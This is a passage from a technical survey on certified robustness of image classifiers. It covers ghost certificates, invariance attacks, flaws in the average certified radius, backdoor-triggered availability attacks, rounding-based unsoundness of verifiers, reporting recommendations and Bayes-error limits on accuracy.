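Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, ignored the budget but kept the changes hard to notice, and produced altered images that certified classifiers both mislabelled and certified. Against randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certificates on average than the unaltered ones at every noise level tested. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where the certificates were about equal at the lowest noise level and smaller for altered images at the two higher levels. Against networks trained with interval bounds for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, altered images received wrong certified labels more often than unaltered images received correct ones.

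Every certificate in these tests was correct. The label was constant in the certified region around the altered image, but the original image lay outside that region. Ghiasi and colleagues make the same point and conclude that certificates, though mathematically rigorous, are not always good indicators of robustness or accuracy. A certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest boundary, and every class has inputs far from its boundaries. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would also produce the label "dog" with a strong certificate. The new finding was that an attacker can get the same result with an image that still looks like the original.

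Certified budgets are small compared with changes that people overlook. A full-size ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Raising each value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255 brightens the picture imperceptibly, but the ℓ2 size of the change is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, which is about three times the common budget of 0.5.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, confirmed the finding on ImageNet with smaller and less visible alterations, including against a smoothing defence that uses a diffusion model, which resisted the attack best of the defences they tested. In one example, the altered image had a certificate about three times as large as the original's but less than a third the size of the alteration, consistent with the inequality above. They state that the attack does not invalidate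 the certificates, but they advise caution in treating a large radius as a sign that a label is correct.

These experiments support Cullen and colleagues' warning about users more than their claim about certificates. The theorem holds in every case, but a user who sees a certified radius of 1 cannot tell whether the alteration was smaller than 1.

### When the true label changes inside the budget

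Everything so far assumes that a permitted change leaves the true label as it was. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what happens when it does not. They compare the classifier f with an oracle O, which gives the label that people would give, and distinguish two failures for an image x that f labels correctly. In both cases the altered version x* lies within the budget:

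| Failure | Classifier's label | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | assumed to stay the same |
| Invariance | stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) | changes: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a classifier's sensitivity to small changes, and certificates rule them out. In an invariance attack, the attacker turns a 3 into a 5 and relies on the classifier to still answer "3". Certified accuracy cannot detect this failure because researchers score nearby inputs against the label of the original image. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) explains that they use this label because the true label of a nearby input is often unknown.

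Tramèr and colleagues ran their main experiment on MNIST, whose images are greyscale with pixel values from 0 to 1. They used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, about 10 and 13 times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. At 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and lighten the black background from 0 to 0.4. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

The researchers made the altered digits in two ways. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched for a similar-looking training image of another digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the value of each pixel in the test digit towards its value in that image, as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also changed 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

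Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original. The unaltered digits caused almost no disagreement, since everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 and over 90% agreed on the other two. The altered digits gave these results:

| ℓ∞ budget | Made by | Share of digits with a new label |
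|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network trained with interval bounds, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing. These agreement rates nearly match the shares of digits to which people still gave the original label. The network mostly kept its old answer whether or not the digit had become a different one.

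If a change within 0.4 makes a 3 look like a 5 to people, a certificate at 0.4 for the original digit guarantees that the network will still label the changed digit "3". A network that agreed with people would have to change its answer, so it could not have that certificate. Hand-made changes altered the label of 88% of a random sample of digits, so a network that always agreed with people could have a certified accuracy of at most about 12% at this budget. That figure is rough because the sample had only 50 digits, but a score of 87% at 0.4 is still evidence against the network.

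Networks without certificates had the same problem. Binary-ABS, a classifier with 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at 0.4, agreed with people on only 8% of the program-made digits whose label had changed, while an undefended network agreed on 51%. These percentages come from a few dozen digits at most, but a series of adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern, with agreement falling as the training budget rose. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem, although networks trained this way with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

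A network can learn such behaviour and still do well on the test set because MNIST is unusually tidy. Its digits are centred and straightened, and the altered versions might never appear even in an infinitely large set collected the same way. Crude features can therefore predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, but presumably a poor one in handwritten digits generally.

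### Whether the proof or the budget is at fault

Tramèr and colleagues say they broke a certified defence, but they call the proof behind the 87% mathematically correct. The network does give the original label to every permitted version of the certified digits. The chosen distance and budget, however, did not guarantee that the digit stayed the same, as they were intended to. Mangal and colleagues make this guarantee an explicit condition of their proof that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Their theorem assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of each image. MNIST with a budget of 0.4 violates the second assumption, so the theorem does not apply.

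This reply keeps the mathematics valid, but the defender must still find a suitable budget, and a single budget may not suit every image. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters a particular image's true label. Many larger changes, such as a slight shift of the whole digit, leave the label alone. A budget below ε* gives no protection against those harmless changes, but raising it above ε* forces the classifier to ignore a real change of label. Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise.

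A better measure of distance would place every image closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given the measure, a program could label every new image correctly by storing one example of each class and using the label of the nearest example.

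For photographs, the evidence that standard budgets are too large is much weaker. The cases that Tramèr and colleagues cite begin at 16/255, twice the usual 8/255, where a change can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. They also cite research which found that changes of 25/255 reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. This evidence therefore does not support the same objection to CIFAR-10 scores at 2/255 and 8/255, although the objection would apply to certificates at several times those budgets.

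Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp budgets as a minimum requirement for safety-critical systems, since nobody can specify in general when two images mean the same thing. A second neural network could measure similarity in meaning instead, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, and the certificate would no longer be sound.

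## What else is needed to judge a defence

Clean and certified accuracy together often fail to show which of two defences is better. Suppose defence A has a clean accuracy of 80% and a certified accuracy of 60%, while defence B has 95% and 45% at the same budget. The choice then depends on how common attacks are. If attackers alter a share p of all inputs, and certified accuracy stands for accuracy on those inputs, the expected accuracies in per cent are

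A: 80(1 − p) + 60p = 80 − 20p

B: 95(1 − p) + 45p = 95 − 50p

Both defences label 70% of inputs correctly at p = 0.5. B is better if attackers alter fewer than half of the inputs, and A if they alter more. With attacks on 1% of inputs, B labels 94.5% correctly and A 79.8%.

Even this ranking may be wrong, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack. A's robust accuracy may lie anywhere from 60% to 80%, and B's anywhere from 45% to 95%. If the true values are a and b, the tie comes at

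p = 15 / (15 + a − b)

With a = 80 and b = 45, A is better once attackers alter 30% of inputs. If b is at least as high as a, A is never better. Testing by attack narrows the range in which the two defences can tie. If the best known attack lowers B's accuracy to 50%, for example, the tie must lie between p = 0.3 and p = 0.6.

The calculation also assumes that attackers pick their inputs at random. Suppose they attack only inputs that the defence labels correctly but cannot certify, and always succeed. A's accuracy then falls to 60% when they alter 20% of inputs, and it cannot fall further. B's accuracy reaches 60% when they alter 35%, so the tie moves to p = 0.35.

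### Certified accuracy over all radii

The ranking of A and B could also reverse at a different budget. The curve of certified accuracy against radius would show this, but papers on randomized smoothing often reduce the curve to one number, the average certified radius. This is the mean over all test images, with a radius of zero for any image that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. It equals the area under the curve, so very large radii on a few images can offset the lack of a certificate on many others.

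Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same label can reach any average radius. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, it labels a tenth of the images correctly, each with the maximum radius of 3.8σ, so its average is 0.38σ. Adding copies raises this average without limit, though slowly. The average rises faster with more noise, because noise does not change the label given by a classifier that ignores its input. At σ = 2.25 the average would be about 0.86, while the best of the trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in their comparison reached 0.844.

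The number of copies can also change the ranking of two classifiers. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same label and is right on half of the images. The other is right on every image, with 90% of the votes each time. Their average certified radii are:

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same label | Right on every image |
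|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead for good.

This happens because the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), rises steeply as the vote share p approaches 1. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, raising an easy image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7 to its radius, as much as raising a hard image's share from 0 to 0.76. Raising the hard image's share only to 0.49 adds nothing, because the method certifies no image with less than half the votes.

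To test whether this bias affects research, Sun and colleagues built a training method that exploits it. The method discards hard images partway through training and concentrates on the easiest of the rest. It had the highest average radius of seven methods on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, it compares as follows with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method:

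| Training method | Average radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Hard images discarded | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The method with the highest average radius is the worst of the three at a budget of 0.25 and the best at 1.75. Sun and colleagues accept that newer training methods have made progress at large radii. But of ten papers that claimed a new record with their own model, seven relied on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

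As a replacement, they propose reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the noise level σ separately for each. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but a system in use has only one σ. Their own method certifies 69.1% of images at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, and 20.6% at a radius of 2 with σ = 1. The classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at a radius of 2, and the one with σ = 1 certifies only 39.4% at a radius of 0.25. A buyer therefore needs the full curve of certified accuracy against radius for the classifier on offer.

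Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares for comparisons where the number of noisy copies may vary. One classifier is clearly better than another if, at each vote share from 0.5 to 1, more of its images reach that share.

### Classes with little protection

A defence can have a certified accuracy of 60% overall but give one class very little protection. Suppose a test set contains 900 speed-limit signs and 100 stop signs, and the defence certifies 65% of the speed-limit signs and 15% of the stop signs. It then certifies 585 + 15 = 600 of the 1,000 signs, or 60%. For an attacker who targets only stop signs, the relevant certified accuracy is 15%.

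Smoothing can create such a gap even when the base classifier is perfect. Take inputs that are points on a line, with cats between −1 and 1 and dogs everywhere else. The smoothed classifier labels a point "cat" only if more than half of its noisy copies land between −1 and 1. At the centre of the cat region this share is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. With unlimited copies, a cat at the centre and a dog at 5 have these certified radii:

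| Noise σ | Votes for "cat" at the centre | Radius of the cat at 0 | Radius of the dog at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.48 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none, the label is "dog" | 4.0 |

As the noise grows, the cat loses its certificate and is then misclassified, while the dog's certificate stays the same. At σ = 1.5, the smoothed classifier never predicts "cat". The class at risk is one that fills a narrow region surrounded by another class.

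Training can widen the gap. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that the correct label still received less than half the votes on 20% to 50% of images after training. On hard images, it received fewer votes under the methods with the highest average radius than under plain training on noisy images. They sorted images by difficulty rather than by class, but if most of the hard images belong to a few classes, those classes lose the most. They warn that a face recognition system could have a high average radius yet never learn certain difficult faces.

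Publishing certified accuracy for each class, or at least for the worst one, would show whether a defence leaves some classes unprotected, but this requires enough test images in each class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a score of 60%. The usual sample of 500 ImageNet images has fewer than one image per class on average, so it cannot reveal an unprotected class.

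### Attacks that force a fallback

A system that checks certificates while in use needs a fallback for inputs that fail the check, such as a simpler program or a person. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, point out that an attacker can aim at the fallback instead of the label. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, then

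average utility = (1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback

average cost = c_model + a × c_fallback

where u is the usefulness of each component and c its cost per input. Suppose usefulness means accuracy, with 95% for the model and 60% for a simple fallback program. An attacker who raises abstentions from 10% to 90% lowers the system's accuracy from 91.5% to 63.5%.

If the fallback is a person, accuracy may not fall, but classification takes longer. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network. If the network takes 0.01 seconds and the person 10, the same attack raises the average time per input from about 1 second to 9. In their example, an app store sends uncertified apps to human reviewers. Enough of these apps could overwhelm the reviewers and block all new releases.

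Lorenz and colleagues showed that someone who influences training can make this happen on demand. Their networks behave normally until a small white square appears in the corner of the image, and then most certificates disappear. In some tests the attacker controlled the whole training process. In others the attacker could only add training images, amounting to 1% of the original number. The table gives the share of images with a certificate, whether or not the label was correct:

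| Test | Attacker's access | Ordinary images | Images with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, ℓ∞ 0.02 | adds 1% of images | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Traffic signs, certified training, ℓ∞ 0.005 | adds 1% of images | 82.2% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.05 | controls training | 94.1% | 0.0% |

The square made almost no difference to untampered networks. A buyer who tests on ordinary images would notice nothing wrong. In the last row, the network even correctly labelled 98.6% of the images with the square.

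According to the paper's abstract, 1% poisoned data can lower the share of certified images by up to 95 points. That drop comes from the test in which the attacker controlled training, while adding 1% of images lowered the share by up to about 85 points.

Certified training limited the loss of certificates at the largest budget, but this was not useful. At 0.05, a poisoned MNIST network still certified 93.6% of the images with the square. However, the five networks trained this way at different budgets labelled only 8.8% of such images correctly on average, so the system would have kept running with certified wrong labels.

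Existing defences against hidden triggers helped little. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the share of certified images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% on ordinary images. Two programs that search for hidden triggers found none, because they look only for triggers that push the classifier towards one particular wrong label.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's entire load, not just the few abstentions seen in testing. They also call for a proven limit on how often an attacker can force the system to abstain. Certified accuracy at twice the budget provides such a limit against attackers who keep to the budget. The limit does not cover the white square, which changes some pixels far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows.

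### Changes outside the certified limit

Certificates for one distance say little about changes measured by another. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for the overlap. For an image with d colour values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every ℓ∞ change up to r/√d, and an ℓ∞ certificate of size r covers every ℓ2 change only up to r. For the usual budgets this gives:

| Certificate | What it covers on CIFAR-10 | What it covers on full-size ImageNet |
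|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | every ℓ∞ change up to 2.3/255 | every ℓ∞ change up to 0.33/255 |
| ℓ∞ size 8/255 | every ℓ2 change up to 0.031 | every ℓ2 change up to 0.031 |

The ℓ∞ certificate covers only about a sixteenth of the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The certificates do not show whether changes outside these limits would fool the classifier.

Patches, shifts and rotations go much further beyond the limits. A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 colour values from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ2 change of √75, or about 8.7. If an image of the same size is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels from one extreme to the other. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible, and its ℓ2 size is √96, or about 9.8, almost twenty times the common ℓ2 budget. A person would still see the same picture. Cullen and colleagues likewise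 say that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

In some applications, the size of the change is the wrong thing to limit. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where an attacker may rewrite any amount of a program as long as it still does its harm and escapes detection.

A developer can respond by certifying the changes that attackers are likely to make. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions in a sequence. They also suggest combining several kinds of certificate, which takes more computation. But if one certificate covers rotations and another covers small pixel changes, neither covers an attacker who rotates the image and then alters its pixels.

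Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break a defence, because the defence's designers never claimed to stop it. They still consider research on such attacks important, since it may show that the defence is of limited use in practice. If the threat model excludes rotations and a rotated image fools the classifier, the published certified accuracy is still correct, but a buyer whose attackers can rotate images should give it little weight.

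Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This helps only against black-box attackers, since a white-box attacker can compute the certificates anyway.

### Computing cost

A system cannot use a defence that runs too slowly, however good its scores. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures certified accuracy, clean accuracy and speed together for defences against adversarial patches.

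PatchCURE builds on PatchCleanser, the recovery defence that runs the network on the image under many pairs of masks. It divides the network into two parts and, like PatchGuard++, masks the features between them instead of the image. Each feature depends on a small region of the image, and only the later part of the network has to run again for every mask. Dividing the network later makes the defence faster, because less of the network has to be rerun, but reduces accuracy, because less of it can draw on the whole image.

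Xiang and colleagues tested a vision transformer with 12 main layers on ImageNet against a 2% patch, using one workstation graphics processor. In the table, the regions are either vertical strips 32 or 16 pixels wide, or squares of 32 × 32 pixels:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Wide strips, masks after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
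| Narrow strips, masks after layer 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| Wide strips, masks after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| Squares, masks before the first layer | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The version with the highest certified accuracy is about 95 times slower than the fastest one, which makes it too slow on this hardware for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. Two of the versions that are fast enough for that camera have almost equal certified accuracy, 47.1% and 47.5%, but one is five times faster and the other has a clean accuracy 5.5 points higher. The fastest version was also the most sensitive to larger patches, so a test with only one patch size would make it look better than it is.

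Better designs can still improve clean accuracy, certified accuracy and speed at once. PatchGuard, an earlier fast defence, had 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy at 177.4 images per second, and PatchCURE's fastest version is better on all three measures.

With wide strips and masks after layer 12, changing the aim from recovery to detection raises certified accuracy by 20.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 13.6 points. The detection version runs at 196.8 images per second, and its clean and certified accuracy are both 64.7%. They are equal because every correctly labelled image that passes without a warning also has a certificate. By the calculation at the start of this section, detection is better only if attackers alter more than about 40% of inputs, even if every warning about an attack counts as a success.

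Memory use and model size matter as well as speed. Two PatchCURE versions with nearly equal speed and accuracy needed 516 and 1,203 megabytes of memory. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues note in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) that one earlier detector relies on an extra network with almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier it protects.

Comparing different families of certificates is harder because they use time and memory in different ways. Cullen and colleagues explain that randomized smoothing's many runs can be spread over any number of processors, each with enough memory for one copy of the network. Bound propagation may need only one pass, but that pass takes a lot of time and memory. They recommend reporting resources, time and the scope for parallel computation together. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, already compares running times on prescribed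 computers, but it does not include smoothing or Lipschitz-based methods.

It also matters which task the published time covers. PatchCURE computes certificates only on labelled test images, so a deployed system needs to run only the masked predictions. A system that checks a certificate for every input must also run the certification.

### Whether the proof covers the deployed program

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) and rounds it to 2²⁴ (16,777,216). A program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in this format therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. The 64-bit format gives 1 in both cases.

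A deployed network rounds as it adds up millions of numbers, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order on each run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the network computed in exact arithmetic but unsound for the deployed program. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed program still rounds.

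Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their predictions when the order or precision of the calculations matches a chosen computer setup. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. Szász and colleagues say that an earlier attack, by Jia and Rinard in 2021, worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different precision, while theirs also works when the precision is the same.

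These networks were designed to deceive, so they do not show how often rounding invalidates certificates on ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both kinds. The certifier was formally verified and used exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. For three ordinary networks, Murray searched around every certified test image for another image within the standard ℓ2 budget that received a different label, and found none. There were false certificates on specially constructed inputs, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

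Murray then changed the weights in a way that makes no difference to the certificates in exact arithmetic but greatly increases the rounding errors. Test accuracy fell by less than two points, and the same search now found false certificates at the standard budgets:

| Altered network | ℓ2 budget | False certificates found | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
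| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss cases. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, removing the 370 false certificates lowers the share of certified images by 3.7 points.

Rounding is therefore mainly a danger when the buyer does not trust the network's supplier, who could also plant one of Lorenz and colleagues' hidden triggers. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish an altered network from an unaltered one, so the buyer cannot rely on its certificates to reveal tampering.

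Murray's remedy adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz test. An image gets a certificate only if

margin > L × ε + rounding allowance

where L limits how fast the margin can change in exact arithmetic. The allowance limits how far rounding can move the outputs, both for the image itself and for every altered version within the budget. This certifier rejected all the false certificates that the search had found, and it takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. By contrast, an earlier verifier that allows for rounding certified almost nothing on four of five image networks in the 32-bit format.

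Murray's method has so far been tested only on fully connected networks, which are simpler than most image classifiers. A computer checked the proofs, but not the Python program that ran the tests. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as another option. It stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point, so the rounding error can be limited in advance.

### What to report

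Certified accuracy is the only score that a better attack cannot lower, provided the proof is sound and the attacker keeps to the threat model. For example, PatchCURE's certified accuracy of 61.6% holds on the test images against any attacker who uses one square patch covering up to 2% of the image.

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but fear that it will lead users to neglect other security measures. That is a good reason to publish the limits of certified accuracy alongside the score, but not to omit the score.

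Papers on detectors need to be equally open about how the threshold was chosen. Yun and colleagues, whose detector has no certificates, set the threshold using clean images that were not used to build the detector. With 999 such images and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. A new clean image from the same source then has at most a 1% chance of scoring above it. This limit may fail if the clean images change, for example because of bad weather, so they also test the detector on such harmless shifts.

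| What to report | Recovery defence | Detection defence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | distance or patch size, budget, and whether the attacker can influence training | the same |
| Clean inputs | clean accuracy and share of abstentions | accuracy with false alarms counted as errors, false alarm rate, and how the threshold was set |
| Certified accuracy | full curve over budgets for one classifier, with the number of test images | strict and inclusive scores at several thresholds |
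| Best adaptive attack | share of labels still correct | share of wrong labels that cause no warning |
| Classes | certified accuracy of the worst class | the same, plus the highest false alarm rate of any class |
| Forced fallback | share of inputs that an attacker can push into abstention | share of inputs on which an attacker can trigger a warning |
| Cost | time and memory per prediction and per certificate, with the hardware | the same, plus the cost of handling warnings |
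| Arithmetic | number format, and whether the proof allows for rounding | the same |

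## The argument that class overlap rules out 100% accuracy

None of the defences described so far comes close to certifying every test image. One explanation is that probability theory forbids it, because some inputs have no certain label. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some inputs occur with more than one label.
2. A classifier gives each input a single label, so it is sometimes wrong on those inputs.
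3. Its expected error therefore cannot fall below a minimum, the Bayes error, which is above zero.
4. Robust and certified accuracy never exceed clean accuracy, so their expected values are also below 100%.

The argument rules out 100% accuracy for every classifier, however large or well trained, but only if some inputs do occur with more than one label.

### The Bayes error

The main attempt to turn this argument into a number is *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, by Zhang and Sun (2024). They give the example of a photograph that seems to show a cat but could show a dog from behind. Suppose that 10% of the photographs in a collection are like this, and that 70% of these show cats:

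| Photograph | Share of inputs | Shows a cat | Shows a dog | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a cat | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear view of a dog | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Animal from behind | 10% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

The best answer to the ambiguous photographs is "cat", which is wrong for 30% of them, or 3% of all inputs. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above 97% on this collection. In general,

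Bayes error = E[1 − maxₖ p(k | x)]

where p(k | x) is the probability that input x has label k, and E is the average over inputs as they occur. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) defines the same quantity for two classes as the lowest error of any classifier, given how common each class is.

Zhang and Sun prove that the Bayes error is above zero exactly when some input occurs with two different labels. This is slightly too strong for inputs that vary continuously. If one class is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2, both include the point 1, but the probability that an input is exactly 1 is zero, so the Bayes error is also zero. For the error to be above zero, the ambiguous inputs must together have a positive probability. This complication does not arise for digital images, because there are only finitely many of them.

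The limit also depends on what information the classifier is given. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies this limit to a program that infers a pupil's misconception about algebra from an answer. If two equally common misconceptions lead to the same wrong answer, and nothing else does, a program given only this answer can be right at most half the time. Another question might separate the two misconceptions, just as a second photograph might show the animal's face. This extra information changes the input and therefore the Bayes error.

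### Random answers and abstention

A classifier cannot exceed the limit by answering at random. Suppose it randomly labels 70% of the ambiguous photographs "cat" and the other 30% "dog". It is then right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, which is worse than the 70% it gets by always answering "cat". *Probe Before You Preach* proves that the limit holds for every randomised classifier whose random choices carry no information about the true label, which includes classifiers that use randomized smoothing.

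A classifier can reach 100% accuracy by abstaining on the ambiguous photographs and labelling all the others correctly, if the score covers only the inputs that receive a label. But clean and certified accuracy, as defined here, count an abstention as a failure, so neither could exceed 90% for this classifier.

### Why a test score can still be 100%

The Bayes error limits expected accuracy, which is the average over all the inputs the source could produce. A classifier can score higher on a finite test set by luck. If the Bayes error is 1%, a classifier that achieves this minimum has a 37% chance of labelling all of 100 randomly chosen images correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰). On 10,000 images it makes 100 mistakes on average, and a perfect score is practically impossible.

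A perfect score is also possible without luck if the developer knows the test set. A program that stores every test image with its label gets 100%, unless the same image appears twice with different labels. Such a program gives no useful predictions for new images.

The same distinction applies to certified accuracy. The failure probability of a smoothing certificate limits how certain the score is, but not how high it can be.

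Overlap clearly limits accuracy on some datasets. Zhang and Sun tested an artificial dataset called Moons, which consists of two crescent-shaped clouds of points. Nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of photographs, but Moons has one, so they could calculate its Bayes error, which is 8.54%. An ordinarily trained network reached 91.23% accuracy, just under the maximum of 91.46%.

### Whether human disagreement is label uncertainty

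For photographs, Zhang and Sun cite CIFAR-10H, for which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked people to relabel CIFAR-10 images. According to Zhang and Sun, more than a third of the images did not have a single fixed label.

The share of images that people disagree about doesn't determine the Bayes error by itself. Suppose people disagree about 35% of images. If 2% of the answers for each of these images differ from the majority, the error from disagreement is 0.7%. If the answers for each are split evenly between two labels, it is 17.5%.

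Whether disagreement counts as error at all depends on what "correct" means. Take an image that 80% of people call a cat and 20% call a dog:

| Meaning of the correct label | Lowest possible error on this image |
|---|---|
| The answer of a randomly chosen person | 20% |
| The majority's answer | 0% |
| The label in the dataset, if the image always has the same one | 0% |
| The animal that was in front of the camera | depends on whether the pixels settle the question |

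In the last case, people may disagree because they are careless or because they overlook a detail that a network could use. Human error is an upper limit on the Bayes error, since people are only one of the possible classifiers. *Refined Statistical Bounds for Classification Error Mismatches with Constrained Bayes Error* (2024) applies this reasoning to speech, where people can recognise words with an error below 1%, so the Bayes error should be even lower.

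A network's error is an upper limit on the Bayes error for the same reason. The best published clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.50%, or 50 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Allowing for sampling error, the Bayes error for the labels in the dataset is probably no more than about 0.65%, unless the network learned from test images or its developers chose it for its score on them.

Yet Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, at 3.1% to 5.2%. Even 3.1% would imply at least 310 mistakes on average on the CIFAR-10 test set. Their method relies on reassessing samples, so the result may describe how often people disagree, but it cannot describe the labels that researchers use to score classifiers.

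Zhang and Sun also argue that some uncertainty is inevitable because cameras and image compression lose information. This is plausible, and even slight uncertainty keeps expected accuracy below 100%. But if the Bayes error is below 1%, overlap in the original data accounts for very little of the gap between 100% and the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, which are around 65% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

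### What overlap does to robust accuracy

An attacker can make the effect of overlap much larger. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that each input is a point on a line. Cats follow N(−1, 1), a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and dogs follow N(1, 1). The best classifier labels points above 0 as dogs and points below 0 as cats. It labels each class correctly with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, so the Bayes error is 15.9%.

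With a budget of 0.5, a dog is safe only if it lies above 0.5. The probability of this is Φ(0.5), so the robust accuracy is 69.1%.

No other classifier does better. An attacker can move every cat up by 0.5 and every dog down by 0.5. The altered inputs then follow N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1), and the highest possible accuracy on them is again Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under a particular attack, so 69.1% is the maximum. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes a proof that a flat boundary is optimal for two such classes when inputs have many dimensions. At a budget of 1, the maximum falls to 50%, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer.

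If the cats are instead spread evenly from −2 to −1 and the dogs evenly from 1 to 2, a boundary at 0 labels every input correctly. It also has 100% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, because every input is at least 1 away from the boundary. A complete verifier could certify every input at that budget.

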